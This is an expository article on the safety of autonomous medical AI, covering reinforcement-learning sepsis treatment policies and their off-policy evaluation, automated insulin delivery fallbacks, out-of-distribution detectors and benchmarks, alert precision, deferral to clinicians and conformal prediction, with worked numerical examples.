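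Too few treatment options can also distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let the program decide only when to intubate patients, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

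### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that they trained it on 17,083 patients with sepsis from Boston intensive-care units and grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that survival was best among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations.

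That sounds impressive, but no patient had received treatment from the AI Clinician. Its developers had to estimate how well it would have done from patients whom doctors had treated, which is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient's history a weight:

w = product over all blocks of π_new(a|s) / π_doctors(a|s).

Each π is the probability of choosing the recorded action, either under the new policy or among the doctors. If the new policy always picks a single action, one disagreement with a patient's doctors makes that patient's weight zero. The estimate therefore depends only on patients whose doctors did exactly what the policy would have done in every block.

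Very few patients were treated as such a system would recommend. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their own learned policy, an average of only 25 out of 3,855 test patients counted toward the result, and their stays were much shorter than usual. One version of the method gave its best score to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, because the only patients left in that calculation were well enough to need neither. Comparing survival with the distance between given and recommended doses was no more reliable. Policies of random doses and no treatment produced much the same pattern as the learned policy, since sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote the Gottesman paper, which appeared before their system.

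Jeter and colleagues later made a similar objection to the AI Clinician itself. They built their own version and found that giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this was a different model trained on far fewer patients. They also pointed out that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor on average than doctors do, so it can't be a no-treatment policy. They had removed rare actions from its options, and in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

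The reply is convincing about the no-treatment policy, but the AI Clinician's score remains doubtful. In the other 237 states, doctors had taken the recommended action at most 5% of the time, and a policy that differs from doctors this often will match few complete patient histories. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called the system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

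*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the AI Clinician, retrained with a 30-point penalty for each decision that fell into one of four dangerous situations, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Doctors had made these decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. The AI Clinician's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, partly because the new score subtracts the penalties. The improvement is modest and covers only dangers that the experts thought to list.

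The developers then ran the system on NHS patients' data in "shadow mode", showing the results only to off-duty clinicians. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next study, in which the system runs in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units.

### Penalising or forbidding rare actions

The simplest remedy is to forbid actions with too few records, as the AI Clinician's developers did. A minimum of 20 patients would remove the low dose from the example above. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes batch-constrained Q-learning, which builds a similar restriction into the learning. Such restrictions also prevent the system from ever recommending a better treatment that doctors have seldom tried. Gottesman and colleagues think this trade-off is reasonable, because old records can't reveal a wonderful treatment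 that nobody has used, but they can still help doctors "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

Conservative Q-learning allows rare actions but lowers their values. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) gives the quantity it minimises as

L = L_TD + α · L_cons.

The first part measures how far the values are from the Q-learning equation. The second, in the form that *DeepEN* (2025) uses for feeding intensive-care patients, is the average value of arbitrary actions minus the average value of the actions doctors took. Making it smaller pushes down actions that are rare in the records. In a simple table with K actions, where L_TD is half the squared error and doctors chose an action with frequency p, its value falls by α × (1/(Kp) − 1). The three doses then come out like this:

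| Vasopressor dose | No penalty | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Medium | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Low | 100 | 45 | −10 |

With α at 1, the low dose still ranks first. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that actions with weak support can keep high values despite the penalty. With α at 2, the low dose falls behind, but it would fall just as far behind if it were a real breakthrough that only three patients had received. The penalty shrinks with more evidence. If 30 patients had received the low dose and 24 had survived, its value would be about 50 and it would rank first again.

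Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, notes that conservative Q-learning needs a great deal of computing power, while a less demanding alternative can end up only copying the recorded behaviour. Wanjari's method penalises each state-action pair according to its distance from the nearest recorded examples, and calculates the penalties once, before training.

Penalising rare actions doesn't prevent a series of common actions from bringing a patient into a rare state. Doctors might often withhold fluid for four hours but almost never for two days. A policy that withholds it in every four-hour block takes a common action each time but ends up with a patient unlike any in the records. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a "guardian" that keeps both states and actions close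 to the data. In tests on 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, policies trained inside a learned simulation of patients almost never agreed with doctors' decisions without the guardian, while the best policy with it agreed 55% of the time.

That policy's estimated mortality was 1.4%, against 6.3% for the doctors. It is hard to believe that adjusting fluids and vasopressors could cut deaths by 78%, and the estimate comes from old records, not from patients treated using the policy. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement with doctors from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9% to 5.5%. In these estimates, staying closer to what doctors did left less room to improve on their results.

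### Vasopressin and other recent results

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision. Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors first treat it with the vasopressor norepinephrine. Each hour, the model decides only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. This narrow choice helps because both options are common in the records. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 others.

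The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started it earlier, at a typical norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. Treatment that agreed with the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81).

This is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had, but it is still not a test of the rule on patients. When both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, the hour matched for only 14% of patients. The link with survival also weakened when the researchers changed their assumptions. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with a margin of error that included no benefit. The result was also not statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks or different reward weights.

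Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, criticise the reward. It subtracts 20 points for a death but adds one each time the norepinephrine dose falls, so enough dose reductions could outweigh a death. They also note that the data lacked important influences on survival, such as which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. In randomised trials, drugs of this type reduced deaths by about 5%, though the margin of error included no reduction. Murray and colleagues still think better timing might help.

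A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho should give a better answer about when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how hospitals alternate between starting it when patients are on a low dose of other vasopressors and waiting until that dose is four times higher. The trial compares deaths within 28 days under early and late treatment, but it does not test the learned rule.

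An average benefit can also hide worse advice for difficult patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated death rate among similar past patients. Across 6,928 patients, it scored better than the doctors, but its advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and in those whose plausible treatments varied widely.

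They then gave 228 critical-care physicians six complex cases, and a panel of experts rated the possible treatments. The model's single recommendation was the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, often by adjusting a poor suggestion to a nearby dose. Physicians without AI advice chose it 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with advice. So this model may be useful as an adviser, but in these cases it would have done much worse acting alone.

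### Automated insulin delivery

Many people with diabetes already wear a system that chooses drug doses by itself. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Choosing insulin doses is much easier than choosing sepsis treatments because it involves one main drug and one main measurement, and the effects of a dose show within hours. A sepsis policy may get its only reward at the end of a hospital stay.

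Insulin systems also have dosing limits. In a comparison, ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators, recommends capping one pump's automated background rate at five times the highest rate programmed for the wearer. Such a cap applies whatever the algorithm calculates, even for a wearer unlike anyone its designers considered.

If the sensor stops working, the insulin pumps switch to a simpler way of dosing. Tandem's Control-IQ+ returns to the wearer's programmed background rates after 20 minutes without readings, according to training slides from Advocate Health (2026). Medtronic's *Safe Basal* says the MiniMed 770G pump switches to a constant rate based on the wearer's past insulin use and ignores current sensor values. If nobody fixes the problem within 90 minutes, the pump goes into manual mode. The iLet pump can run for up to 72 hours on blood glucose readings that the wearer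 enters by hand, according to a comparison from Stony Brook Medicine.

These fallbacks work because a missing reading is easy to detect and most people can manage on a steady background dose of insulin for a while. Sepsis treatment has no equivalent, since a fixed dose of vasopressor could quickly become dangerous as a patient's blood pressure changes. Even for insulin, a fixed rate won't fall when glucose drops or rise after a meal. If the sensor works normally but the wearer's body has begun to respond differently to insulin, nothing may trigger the fallback.

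## Detecting an unfamiliar case before acting on it

An autonomous system has to detect an unfamiliar case before it acts. An insulin pump, for example, can easily detect a missing reading, but it is much harder to detect that a valid reading comes from a patient unlike those in the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors attempt this by scoring how unusual each case looks compared with the training cases.

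### One scan, from image to alert

Software that outlines lung tumours on CT scans will probably outline one even when the patient has a blood clot in the lung and no cancer. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, report that their outlining model falsely marked at least one tumour on almost 90% of scans from outside its intended use. Their detector, RF-Deep, starts from these outlines.

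RF-Deep first cuts four cubes out of the scan, each 128 millimetres wide and containing the supposed tumour. It then passes the cubes through the outlining model's early and middle layers, which turn images into numbers called features. Some of the 1,488 features reflect fine texture and others reflect larger structures.

The features go to a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests. The forest estimates the probability that each cube comes from an unfamiliar scan, and the scan's score is the average of the four estimates. If the hospital has set the threshold at 0.4 and this patient's scan scores 0.7, the software withholds its outline and raises an alert, typically so that a clinician can take over. If the scan scores 0.2, the software passes on the outline of a tumour that doesn't exist.

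The threshold is a choice about which mistakes to accept. Lowering it catches more unfamiliar scans but also interrupts more ordinary ones.

### Four ways to compute the score

RF-Deep's forest must be trained on both familiar and unfamiliar scans, but many detectors need only familiar ones. Two common kinds of these detectors use the diagnostic model's scores for its possible answers, s₁ to s_K, and two others use its features.

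**Maximum softmax probability** is the model's confidence in its favourite answer:

MSP = max(p₁, …, p_K).

Here p₁ to p_K are the softmax percentages from the section on model failures. The detector flags a case if the highest of them is low. This assumes that a model will be less confident about an unfamiliar case, which is often wrong.

**The energy score** keeps some information that softmax discards:

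E = −log(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

Suppose a model scores two possible answers, giving them 8 and 2 for a familiar scan and 3 and −3 for an odd one. The gap is 6 in both cases, so softmax gives the top answer 99.8% confidence each time. The energies, however, are about −8 and −3. The second scan contains only weak evidence for either answer, and a detector that flags energies above −5 would catch it.

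**Mahalanobis distance** ignores the answers and measures how far the case's features, z, lie from those of the training cases:

D² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average of the features among training cases with answer c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary and move together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where training cases vary a lot. For example, being 10 away from a feature's average adds 1 to D² if the feature's standard deviation is 10, but adds 100 if it is 1.

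**Nearest-neighbour distance** is simpler still:

D_k = distance from z to the k-th closest training case.

With k at 5, a case looks familiar only if at least five training cases lie close by, so a single outlier in the training data can't make it look familiar. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this method doesn't assume that the training cases form oval clusters around their averages.

The earlier blood test shows why the choice matters. The training values ran from 1 to 10, but a laboratory switched units and reported a 60. Softmax gave the 60 more confidence than an ordinary patient's 7, and energy has the same fault. If the model's score for "disease" is the value minus 5 and its score for "no disease" is always 0, the energy is about −2 for the 7 and −55 for the 60, so the 60 rates as more familiar. But if the training values averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2, D² computed directly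 on the test value is 1 for the 7 and 756 for the 60, and the 60 is at least 50 away from the nearest training value.

### How to measure a detector

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates an unfamiliar case as more unusual than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. A detector that scores well below that is worse than no detector, because it usually rates the unfamiliar case as the more familiar of the two.

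The other common figure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar cases that also pass. Some instead set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, then measure the share of familiar cases that are flagged. The figures below use the first method, so a high FPR95 means that many unfamiliar cases pass as familiar.

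A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. On the scans with lung clots, a detector based on the outlining model's highest raw score had an AUROC of 89% but failed to flag 40% of them at the FPR95 threshold.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested something close to the blood-test example on real intensive-care records. They multiplied one measurement by 1,000 and checked whether detectors flagged the change. On the larger of their two databases, with a common type of network called a ResNet, the AUROC was 17% for softmax and 19% for energy, compared with 88% for nearest neighbours and 91% for Mahalanobis distance. Softmax reached 71% with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but in a simpler test transformers were still overconfident in some directions.

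### Obvious and subtle unfamiliarity

Some unfamiliar inputs are easy to catch. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray entered into software for retinal photographs. Researchers call such cases far-OOD. Near-OOD cases, such as a chest scan that shows a different disease, resemble the training data much more closely.

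A detector's reported accuracy therefore depends heavily on which cases its developers chose to test it on. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on only 100 images, half of them brain MRI scans and half other images, such as photographs and X-rays. The test set had no brain CT scans or damaged MRI images, which would have been harder to tell apart from undamaged brain MRI scans.

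Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan gave RF-Deep a more demanding test. They built their outlining model from 317 lung cancer scans, after preliminary training on 10,432 others, then tested detectors on 140 new lung cancer scans and 1,916 scans of other kinds. RF-Deep and Mahalanobis distance on the same features were both almost perfect at detecting scans of kidney cancer and of healthy abdomens. For chest scans with lung clots, RF-Deep had an AUROC of 95.8% and missed 15% of the scans, while Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87.3% and missed 45%. For chest scans of patients who had tested negative for COVID-19, RF-Deep missed 26% and Mahalanobis distance missed 59%.

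RF-Deep did better largely because its forest had trained on other scans of the same unfamiliar kind. This training takes few scans, since 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar ones were enough for good results. A hospital can predict some mix-ups, such as a scan of the wrong body part, and collect examples in advance, but it can't do this for a new disease. The better estimate for unexpected cases comes from another test, in which Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained the forest on three kinds of unfamiliar scan and tested it on the fourth. The share of missed scans rose from 15% to 26% for lung clots and from 26% to 43% for the COVID-negative patients.

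### The larger benchmarks

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors across 14 medical datasets. Most of the detectors had been developed on everyday photographs. The researchers trained three separate models to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The near-OOD cases included other cancers, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours.

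Azizmalayeri and colleagues did the same for tables of clinical data. They used records of 54,826 intensive-care patients from one database and 18,180 from another, and trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. In the far test, they treated patients from the other database as unfamiliar. In one near test, they trained the model only on patients over 70 and treated younger patients as unfamiliar.

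The four basic scores compare as follows. The image figures are near-OOD averages over the three tasks, and the intensive-care figures are for a ResNet trained on the larger database.

| Score | Images: AUROC | Images: unfamiliar cases let through | Intensive care, other database: AUROC | Intensive care, younger patients: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 53% | 92% | 64% | 47% |
| Energy | 49% | 92% | 64% | 47% |
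| Nearest neighbour | 72% | 63% | 91% | 50% |
| Mahalanobis | 79% | 51% | 97% | 52% |

Scores based on the model's features clearly outperformed those based on its answers. In the surgery task, Gutbrod and colleagues found that when the model answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images from robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments it had never trained on.

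Even Mahalanobis distance missed half of the subtle cases in the image tests. Its performance also varied widely around its average, with an AUROC of 96% for brain scans but only 63% for tissue slides. Some differences that are obvious to a person were hard for it to detect. It scored 51%, no better than chance, at telling gallbladder surgery from eye surgery and pictures of the bowel.

One detector in the comparison had a much better near-OOD average, 96%. It combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, including the early ones that respond to colours and edges. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. The detector was nearly perfect on slides that differed in species, scanner and laboratory as well as cancer type, but much worse on slides that showed a different cancer but came from the same scanner and laboratory. It seems to detect mainly new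 equipment, which is useful for a product like DERM Zero but won't help with a new disease photographed by the usual camera.

All of these image results are also somewhat optimistic, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on other samples from the same unfamiliar datasets. A hospital couldn't do that for a truly new kind of case.

The intensive-care results for younger patients are harder to interpret. All the detectors were close to guessing, but many younger patients may have measurements like those of older ones, which would leave little to detect. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026), a doctoral thesis that builds on this benchmark, concludes that current methods catch obvious cases and struggle with subtle ones. It also reports that models for comparing intensive-care units and models for predicting falls were less accurate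 for OOD patients, so unfamiliarity is worth detecting in clinical records.

Vision-language models, which train on images paired with text, might be better at recognising unfamiliar images because they learn from far more varied material. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, presented at the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging) tested this. These models score how closely an image matches each of several written descriptions, such as "a fundus image showing diabetic retinopathy". The detector applies softmax to the scores and flags the image if the highest resulting score is low.

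The eye model FLAIR was good at telling diabetic retinopathy from healthy eyes, with an AUROC of 94%. Its AUROC for detecting that an eye had glaucoma or macular degeneration instead was 54%. IDx-DR was not built to find these diseases, so this kind of detector would have been little help to patients in the IDx-DR trial who may have had them.

Ju and colleagues improved this to 67% by using more detailed, ChatGPT-written descriptions of the lesions, the organ and the type of image. For images from an unfamiliar wide-angle eye camera, the same change raised the AUROC from 42% to 88%. But for a model that reads chest X-rays, more detailed descriptions lowered the AUROC for everyday photographs from 63% to 35%, and one version scored only 13%. Some of the medical models put nearly all everyday photographs into a single disease category with high confidence. Extra training on a few familiar images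 helped in most cases, but no method was best for every kind of shift.

### What 590 alerts are worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 95 unfamiliar cases and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 95 of its 590 alerts, or 16%, are correct.

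In general, if p is the share of unfamiliar cases, d the share of them the detector catches and f the share of familiar cases it flags, the share of alerts that are right is

p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f].

If 10% of cases were unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of familiar cases would be right in 68% of its alerts. If only 1% were unfamiliar, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of familiar cases for half its alerts to be right.

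The detector may be worth using even though only 16% of its alerts are for unfamiliar cases. The system still handles 9,410 cases alone, and only 5 of those are unfamiliar, about 1 in 1,900 compared with 1 in 100 without the detector. However, clinicians must review 6% of cases and will find nothing unusual in five alerts out of six, which could lead them to dismiss alerts.

The detectors in the benchmarks would do worse. The next table shows how they would perform on the same 10,000 cases if their published rates held and the threshold were set to flag 5% of familiar cases.

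| Detector and test | Unfamiliar cases caught, of 100 | Total alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 590 | 16% |
| RF-Deep, lung clots | 85 | 580 | 15% |
| RF-Deep, COVID-negative scans, kind not in its training | 57 | 552 | 10% |
| Mahalanobis, average over near-OOD medical images | 49 | 544 | 9% |
| Softmax, average over near-OOD medical images | 8 | 503 | 2% |

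Flagging 5% of all cases at random would catch 5 of the 100 unfamiliar cases, so the softmax detector is hardly worth running. The number of alerts barely changes from row to row because nearly all of them come from familiar cases, so a hospital can't judge how well a detector works by counting only its alerts.

### Unfamiliar cases that are right, familiar cases that are wrong

Even a perfect OOD detector would not reliably identify a model's mistakes, because a model can perform well on unfamiliar cases. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan built their outlining model on scans made with contrast dye on Siemens machines. It remained about as accurate on scans from another manufacturer's machines and on scans without dye. Flagging every such scan as unfamiliar would be correct in a sense, but it would waste clinicians' time.

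*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that making a model robust to small changes in its images conflicts with detecting unfamiliar ones. Developers want a model to give the same answer when an image is a little noisy or comes from another hospital, so they train it to ignore such differences. A detector that relies on the same model then has less information to work with. Conversely, when Li and colleagues trained an image model to be unsure about a set of outside images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

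Errors on familiar cases have several causes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a model can have gaps inside the region its training data covers. For example, developers may choose the settings that give the best average score and end up with a model that never learned one rare type of case. Other familiar cases are hard. A mole may sit on the border between benign and malignant, and a model that is unsure about it is behaving properly. Li and colleagues distinguish doubt about which answer is right from doubt about whether the case belongs to the training distribution. Softmax-based detectors do not separate the two, so they flag the borderline mole and may miss a confident mistake on an unfamiliar case.

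In the invented example from the first section, 100 unfamiliar cases led to 30 errors. With the detector, only 5 of those cases get through, causing 1.5 errors on average. But if the system also gets 2% of the 9,900 familiar cases wrong, that adds 198 errors. The detector will flag only about 10 of these if they look no stranger than the other familiar cases. Nearly all the remaining errors would be on familiar kinds of patients.

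Detectors do not reliably catch the unfamiliar cases that do the most damage. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify skin lesions using 25,266 images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested them on images with ink on the skin, which doctors often use to mark a lesion. When Mahalanobis distance was used to detect these images, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Yet black ink lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20. Across ink colours, lost accuracy correlated only weakly with ease of detection (0.39).

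Anthony and colleagues found that most of the 40 detectors they tried were better at detecting an unfamiliar feature when it resembled what the model had been trained to look for. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. To check that resemblance was the cause, the researchers trained models on chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, which normally looks bright, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but when the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

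The Mahalanobis formula is part of the explanation. Changes in ink colour tended to move the features in directions where the training images already varied a lot, and the formula gives less weight to those directions. Anthony and colleagues reduced the effect by removing the directions most sensitive to colour, but they needed examples of the coloured objects to find those directions.

### Why no detector works for every unknown shift

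That need for examples comes up again and again, and there is a mathematical reason for it. Bayes' rule says that the odds that a case x is unfamiliar are proportional to

P(x | unfamiliar) / P(x | familiar).

The training data can provide the denominator of this fraction, but the numerator depends on what the unfamiliar cases look like, which nobody knows. Li and colleagues use this argument against detectors that estimate only how common a case is in the training data.

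A sensible rule for flagging unfamiliar cases can still miss some kinds of them. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in familiar patients, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a hospital is willing to flag 5% of those patients. If it expects unfamiliar patients to have higher values, it should flag everything above 1.64. This catches 64% of patients from a group whose average is 2, but almost nobody from a group whose average is −2. Flagging values beyond 1.96 in either direction catches 52% of each group. Neither rule catches a broken sensor that always reads close to 0, because its readings look more typical than those of real patients.

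Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, turn this into general theorems. They show that if familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap, no method is guaranteed to get close to the best possible detector whatever the unfamiliar cases turn out to be, even when given more and more familiar examples. Overlap is common in medicine. The earlier example of COVID-19 patients before and after vaccination is an extreme case, because two records can be identical in everything the model receives, so no calculation can separate them.

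Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar cases can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. A detector learns from a limited number of familiar cases, and inputs between or around those could be familiar or unfamiliar. For a standard type of neural network, they show that success without overlap is guaranteed only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also prove more encouraging results for restricted settings, including images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. This fits the benchmarks, where detectors usually do well on obvious cases. They advise designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

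The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for that to help much. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a better reason for optimism in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, where they argue that the existing theory is too pessimistic. Roughly, uniform learning requires a single amount of data to be enough for every possible problem, while non-uniform learning lets the amount depend on the problem. Several cases that are impossible under the uniform requirement become possible under the non-uniform one. This matters for theory, but a hospital that doesn't know which shift is coming can't know whether it has enough data.

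Making models larger improves detection only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 54%. Very large models trained on varied images learn many more features, but even with the largest one tested, any detector using its features would have an error of more than 5% on a hard set of images. Adding a "something else" category worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar images that came later.

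For some patients, a hospital can avoid the problem by not relying on the image. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between a model's training data and its operational design domain, the conditions under which its makers claim it is safe. A detector working from a photograph might miss the man with the laser-scarred retina, but staff could find out that he probably falls outside IDx-DR's label by asking whether he has ever had laser treatment on his eyes. Such questions can cover only the exclusions that somebody thought to write down.

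## Handing uncertain cases to a clinician

When an OOD score or a question at the front desk raises a warning, the system can defer, which means passing the case to a clinician to decide. A deferral rule determines which cases to pass on, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. The score may be the model's confidence, an OOD score or a combination of both.

### Coverage and retained error

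Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides alone. The retained error rate is the share of those cases that it gets wrong. If g(x) is the model's confidence in case x and τ is the threshold, then

coverage = (cases with g(x) ≥ τ) / (all cases)

retained error = (wrong answers with g(x) ≥ τ) / (cases with g(x) ≥ τ).

In this invented example, a system would get 45 of 1,000 cases wrong if it decided them all:

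| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | System's errors | Retained error | Clinicians' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 45 | 4.5% | 0 | 45 |
| 80% | 92% | 21 | 2.3% | 12 | 33 |
| 95% | 80% | 9 | 1.1% | 18 | 27 |
| 99% | 60% | 3 | 0.5% | 28 | 31 |

A manufacturer that reported only retained error would choose the 99% threshold, but patients would do better with 95%. Moving from 95% to 99% hands clinicians another 200 cases. The system would have got 6 of those wrong, whereas the clinicians get 10 wrong. The best threshold therefore depends on the clinicians' accuracy as well as the model's.

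Raising the confidence threshold reduces errors on the cases a model keeps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this on seven models that detect glaucoma, using 101,442 retinal photographs. They trained two of the models to treat "defer" as an extra answer. The other five estimated their own uncertainty and deferred when it exceeded a threshold. Both models trained to defer chose the right images at low deferral rates, but their accuracy on the images they kept fell once one deferred more than about 15% of images and the other more than about 40%. One had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

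Three of the uncertainty-based models improved steadily as they deferred more cases. When the researchers added random noise to the images, only two still improved this way. On photographs from a camera that wasn't used for the training data, all seven models classified so badly that the researchers saw no point in measuring deferral.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It needs a calibration set, a group of patients whose true outcomes are known and whose data played no part in training. Each calibration patient gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so a low score means the model did well. With n patients and an error target of α, the cutoff q is the r-th smallest score, where

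r = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 500 calibration patients and a 5% target, 501 × 0.95 is 475.95, so the cutoff is the 476th smallest score. If a new patient comes from the same mix as the calibration set, their score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 476 is 476/501, or 95.01%. Using the 475th score would give 94.8%, just short of 95%.

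The system then keeps every answer whose score for the new patient is no higher than q. Suppose q is 0.7. If the model gives a 90% probability of disease, "disease" scores 0.1 and stays, while "no disease" scores 0.9 and drops out. If the model gives 60%, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and both answers stay. A natural deferral rule is for the system to act when exactly one answer is left and call a clinician otherwise.

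The guarantee means that the true answer will be among those the system keeps for at least 95% of patients. A patient for whom it keeps both answers can't count as an error, because one of them must be true. If the system keeps both answers for 400 of 1,000 patients, all 50 permitted errors could fall among the other 600. The error rate among these retained cases would then be 8.3%, even though the system had met its 5% target.

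The guarantee is also only an average, over both the calibration set and the new patient, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A system can therefore meet its target and still be wrong about every patient of a rare kind. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured how uneven coverage can be, where coverage is how often the kept answers include the true one. The study predicted deaths among 106,488 intensive-care patients at 82 hospitals, with a 90% target, and compared patients who had a particular measurement on record with those who didn't. With a single cutoff, the worse-served group missed the target by about 3 to 4 percentage points on average. In a second test, across care units within one hospital, the gap was 6 to 8 points.

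Giving each group its own cutoff cut these gaps by a median of 1.9 points. But when You and colleagues examined the 82-hospital data one hospital at a time, the improvement shrank for all three models, and for one the gaps widened. Pooled figures can hide such problems, because 85% coverage at one hospital and 95% at another average to the 90% target.

The guarantee no longer holds if new patients come from a different mix, which is when an autonomous system most needs it. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, built five models of chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients in India and tested them on 97 patients in Boston. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 80% to 98% on the Indian test patients and 21% to 25% on the Boston ones. This was a deliberately harsh test on few patients. The disease was much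 rarer in Boston, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing there and had to be filled in with typical Indian values. Still, one model gave a single answer for every Boston patient and was wrong for about 76% of them, so a rule of deferring to a clinician whenever more than one answer remained would not have deferred anyone.

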